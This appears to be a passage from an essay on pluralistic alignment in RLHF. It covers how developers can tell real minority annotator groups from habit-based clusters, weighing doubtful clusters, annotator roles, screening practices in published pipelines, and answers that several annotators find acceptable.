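Research on classifiers had already found that worst-case training is sensitive to noise, because it concentrates on the examples a model handles worst, a high share of which are mislabeled. *DORO* (2021) found that flipping 20% of the labels in one dataset barely affected ordinary training but badly degraded two worst-case methods. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reduces the problem by considering only groups that simple features can describe, which leaves out random errors. With preference data, a similar restriction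 would probably exclude annotators who guess but not those who choose by length, because length is a simple feature.

Real minorities can also do badly under worst-off training if they are small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, attribute this to fitting each group's reward model on that group's answers alone. In their film-review experiment, a simulated minority's average score was 0.67 when it made up 20% of annotators and 0.59 when it made up 1%. Training on its true preferences gave 0.81. Their method learns shared features from everyone's answers, then uses each group's answers to fit only that group's weights. This raised the scores to 0.73 and 0.69. On maths problems, it helped minorities of 10% or less but did worse than the original method at 15% and 20%. The method is useful if the groups are real, but it could also fit a small habit-based cluster more accurately.

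Another option is to focus on a fixed share of people instead of the worst-off group. Kim and colleagues evaluate policies partly by the average outcome for the worst-off 30% of users. In the three-policy example, this average is 0.47 for Q, 0.43 for R and 0.23 for P, so Q wins even with the false cluster included. But R would win if the cluster grew beyond 12.5% while the minority stayed at 20%. The measure would also reduce a small real minority's influence, just as it reduces the false cluster's.

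### Discarding a real minority

Now suppose the developer discards both the habit-based cluster and the real minority as noise. Only the majority remains, so every training goal leads to P. The table shows the rewards of the majority and the minority, in that order:

| Training goal | Groups identified correctly | False cluster included | Real minority discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | P: 0.9, 0.3 | P: 0.9, 0.3 | P: 0.9, 0.3 |
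| Separate models | P and Q: 0.9, 0.6 | P and Q: 0.9, 0.6 | P for both: 0.9, 0.3 |
| Best for the worst-off group | Q: 0.6, 0.6 | R: 0.5, 0.4 | P: 0.9, 0.3 |

Averaging is robust to both mistakes here only because it already disregards the minority. Discarding a minority can also be hard to notice, because if the developer removes its answers from the test data too, P appears to earn 0.9.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* compared ways of handling disagreement when training models to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, and using only items everyone agreed on by 0.039. Keeping every rating gives the model more training examples, which might explain some of its advantage. But averaging and majority voting both produce one label per item, so the number of examples can't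 explain why averaging did better. The average reflects how many people objected, which seems to have helped. The toxicity scores don't measure whether outvoted annotators preferred the resulting model.

### What to do with a doubtful cluster

A developer who isn't sure whether a cluster is real can exclude it, give it less weight, keep it or collect more data. Let $p$ be the probability that the cluster reflects a real difference in values. Keeping it is better than excluding it if:

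$$p > \frac{C_{\text{keep}}}{C_{\text{keep}} + C_{\text{exclude}}}$$

$C_{\text{keep}}$ is the cost of keeping a false cluster, and $C_{\text{exclude}}$ is the cost of excluding a real one.

In the three-policy example, worst-off training selects R if the developer keeps the doubtful cluster and Q otherwise. Keeping a false cluster lowers the worst-off real group's reward from 0.6 to 0.4, and excluding a real one lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2. Both mistakes lower the reward by 0.2, so the developer should keep the cluster if it is more likely real than not. A developer who considers ignoring a real minority four times as bad as keeping a false cluster should keep the cluster if the probability that it is real is above 20%.

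The harm depends on how the developer judges outcomes. Judged by the average, R is worse than Q even if the cluster is real (0.48 against 0.56), so no probability that it is real would justify choosing R.

Developers have to estimate the probability $p$ from tests such as reversing the order of responses or matching their lengths, because it differs from the membership probability that a clustering method outputs.

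When training on the average, the developer can simply give the cluster less weight. With $p = 0.5$, each member counts as half a person, and the cluster's share falls from 10% to about 5%. In worst-off training, multiplying the cluster's rewards by $p$ would backfire, because lower rewards make the cluster look even worse off. The developer should instead average the lowest reward over the two possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Q's lowest reward is 0.6 if the cluster is false and 0.2 if it is real, which averages to $0.6 - 0.4p$. R's is 0.4 either way, so the choice again changes at $p = 0.5$.

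*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) offers methods for classifiers when group membership is uncertain, including assigning people to groups by probability. These methods address uncertainty about who belongs to a group, but not about whether the group's answers reflect values.

More data is most valuable when the decision is close. At $p = 0.5$, either choice has an expected loss of 0.1, and a test that is correct 90% of the time would reduce this to 0.02. At $p = 0.95$, the same test would not change this developer's decision, because even a result of "false" would leave a 68% probability that the cluster is real.

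The new data also has to be of the right kind. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use AI simulations for most labels and choose whose human labels to buy with a limited budget. When they prioritised a chosen group and poorly represented individuals, buying human labels for 20% of comparisons closed 75–86% of the gap in predictive performance between training on AI labels and on true ones. A developer could spend such a budget on a doubtful cluster, using comparisons that separate length from content.

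### What are the annotators for?

The harm in ignoring a group depends on why developers consulted its members. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that anyone who claims to represent diverse preferences must state whose preferences define success. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators, with different consequences for people who disagree.

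Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. In that case, the designers can overrule them, and a group that disagrees with the designers is mistaken by the project's own standard, even if its members read carefully.

Annotators may instead provide evidence. If the evidence is about a fact, such as a safe dose of medicine, a dissenting group matters if its members know something that others don't. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites an argument that majority votes can be systematically wrong about statements that target a group with few members among the annotators. If the evidence is about what a community finds offensive, the dissenters' views are part of what developers want to measure, so Coyne recommends using the percentage who object instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

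In the third role, annotators have authority as representatives of a public. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose decisions give developers a reason to act even when the developers disagree. This requires that annotators be selected randomly or representatively, and that developers accept the result as binding. Removing representatives because they disagree would defeat the purpose. The majority may still outvote them, although Coyne suggests that giving some groups extra weight can be justified.

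These roles also have different implications for people who answer by habit:

| Role | Careful dissenters | People who answer by habit |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | retrain or remove | remove |
| Evidence about facts | find out what they know | remove |
| Evidence about a community's views | keep in proportion to their share of the community | replace with similar people who read the items |
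| Authority as representatives | keep | unclear |

The last case is difficult because representatives matter because of who they are as well as what they say. Elections count the vote of someone who always ticks the first name, and some places rotate the order of names on the ballot so that such votes roughly cancel out. Developers could randomise the order of responses without removing any representatives. Response length is harder to balance, and a representative who never reads the responses has arguably not made a decision.

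Worst-off-group training fits the third role best because it treats each group's interests as deserving protection. It makes little sense when annotators are extending the designers' judgement or reporting on medicine doses, because a group that disagrees in those cases has no claim to a better outcome.

Coyne recommends separate training processes for different qualities. Designers could decide a chatbot's tone, for example, while representatives of the public could decide whether it takes a position on a political controversy. Coyne acknowledges that this leaves open how to combine the results. With separate processes, though, a developer can at least exclude a doubtful cluster from one and keep it in another.

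### How published pipelines screen annotators

Coyne's survey of published training projects describes very different methods of screening annotators. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, OpenAI's team wrote that it was aligning the model to its researchers' preferences. To select annotators, the team used 75% agreement with the researchers as a soft cutoff, compared applicants' rankings with the researchers' own, and scored the responses applicants wrote to sensitive prompts.

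The careful dissenter from the earlier example agrees with the majority on 70% of comparisons, so this person falls below the cutoff if the researchers share the majority's view. The length-chooser, at 60%, would also fail. Rejecting both is consistent for a project that openly extends its designers' judgement. But presenting the model as reflecting the public's values would then be misleading, and Coyne warns that such claims can make responsibility appear to shift from developers to annotators.

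In a 2022 paper, Anthropic's team let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and didn't filter them by agreement. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned a small number whose work was very poor. A careful annotator who disagrees with the others could easily pass this screening. So could one who writes well but chooses responses by length, because the quality of someone's conversations doesn't show how they compare responses.

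These descriptions are several years old, and the companies may now screen annotators differently.

### When several answers are acceptable

Some apparent disagreement may arise only because annotators have to pick one answer. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that several answers can be valid at once. Asked when Malaysia became independent, one person may say 1957, when Malaya did, and another 1963, when Malaya joined other territories to form Malaysia. Both are reasonable, but a method that keeps only the most popular answer treats the other as a failure.

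Twenty Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts on contested local topics. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. For 79% of prompts, at least two of the responses were acceptable to a majority.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had clicked "acceptable" at random 65% of the time, about 80% of prompts would have given the same result. Chua and colleagues checked for indiscriminate acceptance and found that people who accepted more responses weren't noticeably less likely to choose ones with majority support. Random clicking would produce the same pattern, so this check can't rule it out. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. On whether to use Malay in a private company, for example, all three accepted practical advice, and two also accepted an answer that explained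 the tension between national identity and business norms.

If annotators often find both responses acceptable, forcing them to choose one could create false clusters. Those who break ties by length would look like one group and those who break them by position like another, even though all of them would be content with either response. Asking annotators which responses they find acceptable would reveal this.

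It could also lead to a different choice of policy. Suppose people in the three-policy example find a policy acceptable if its reward is at least 0.5. P is then acceptable to 70% of people, Q to 90% and R to 80%. Q also comes first without the false cluster, so the cluster no longer changes the decision. This result depends on the threshold. If people accept a reward of 0.4, R becomes acceptable to everyone and overtakes Q, whereas the two would tie without the false cluster.
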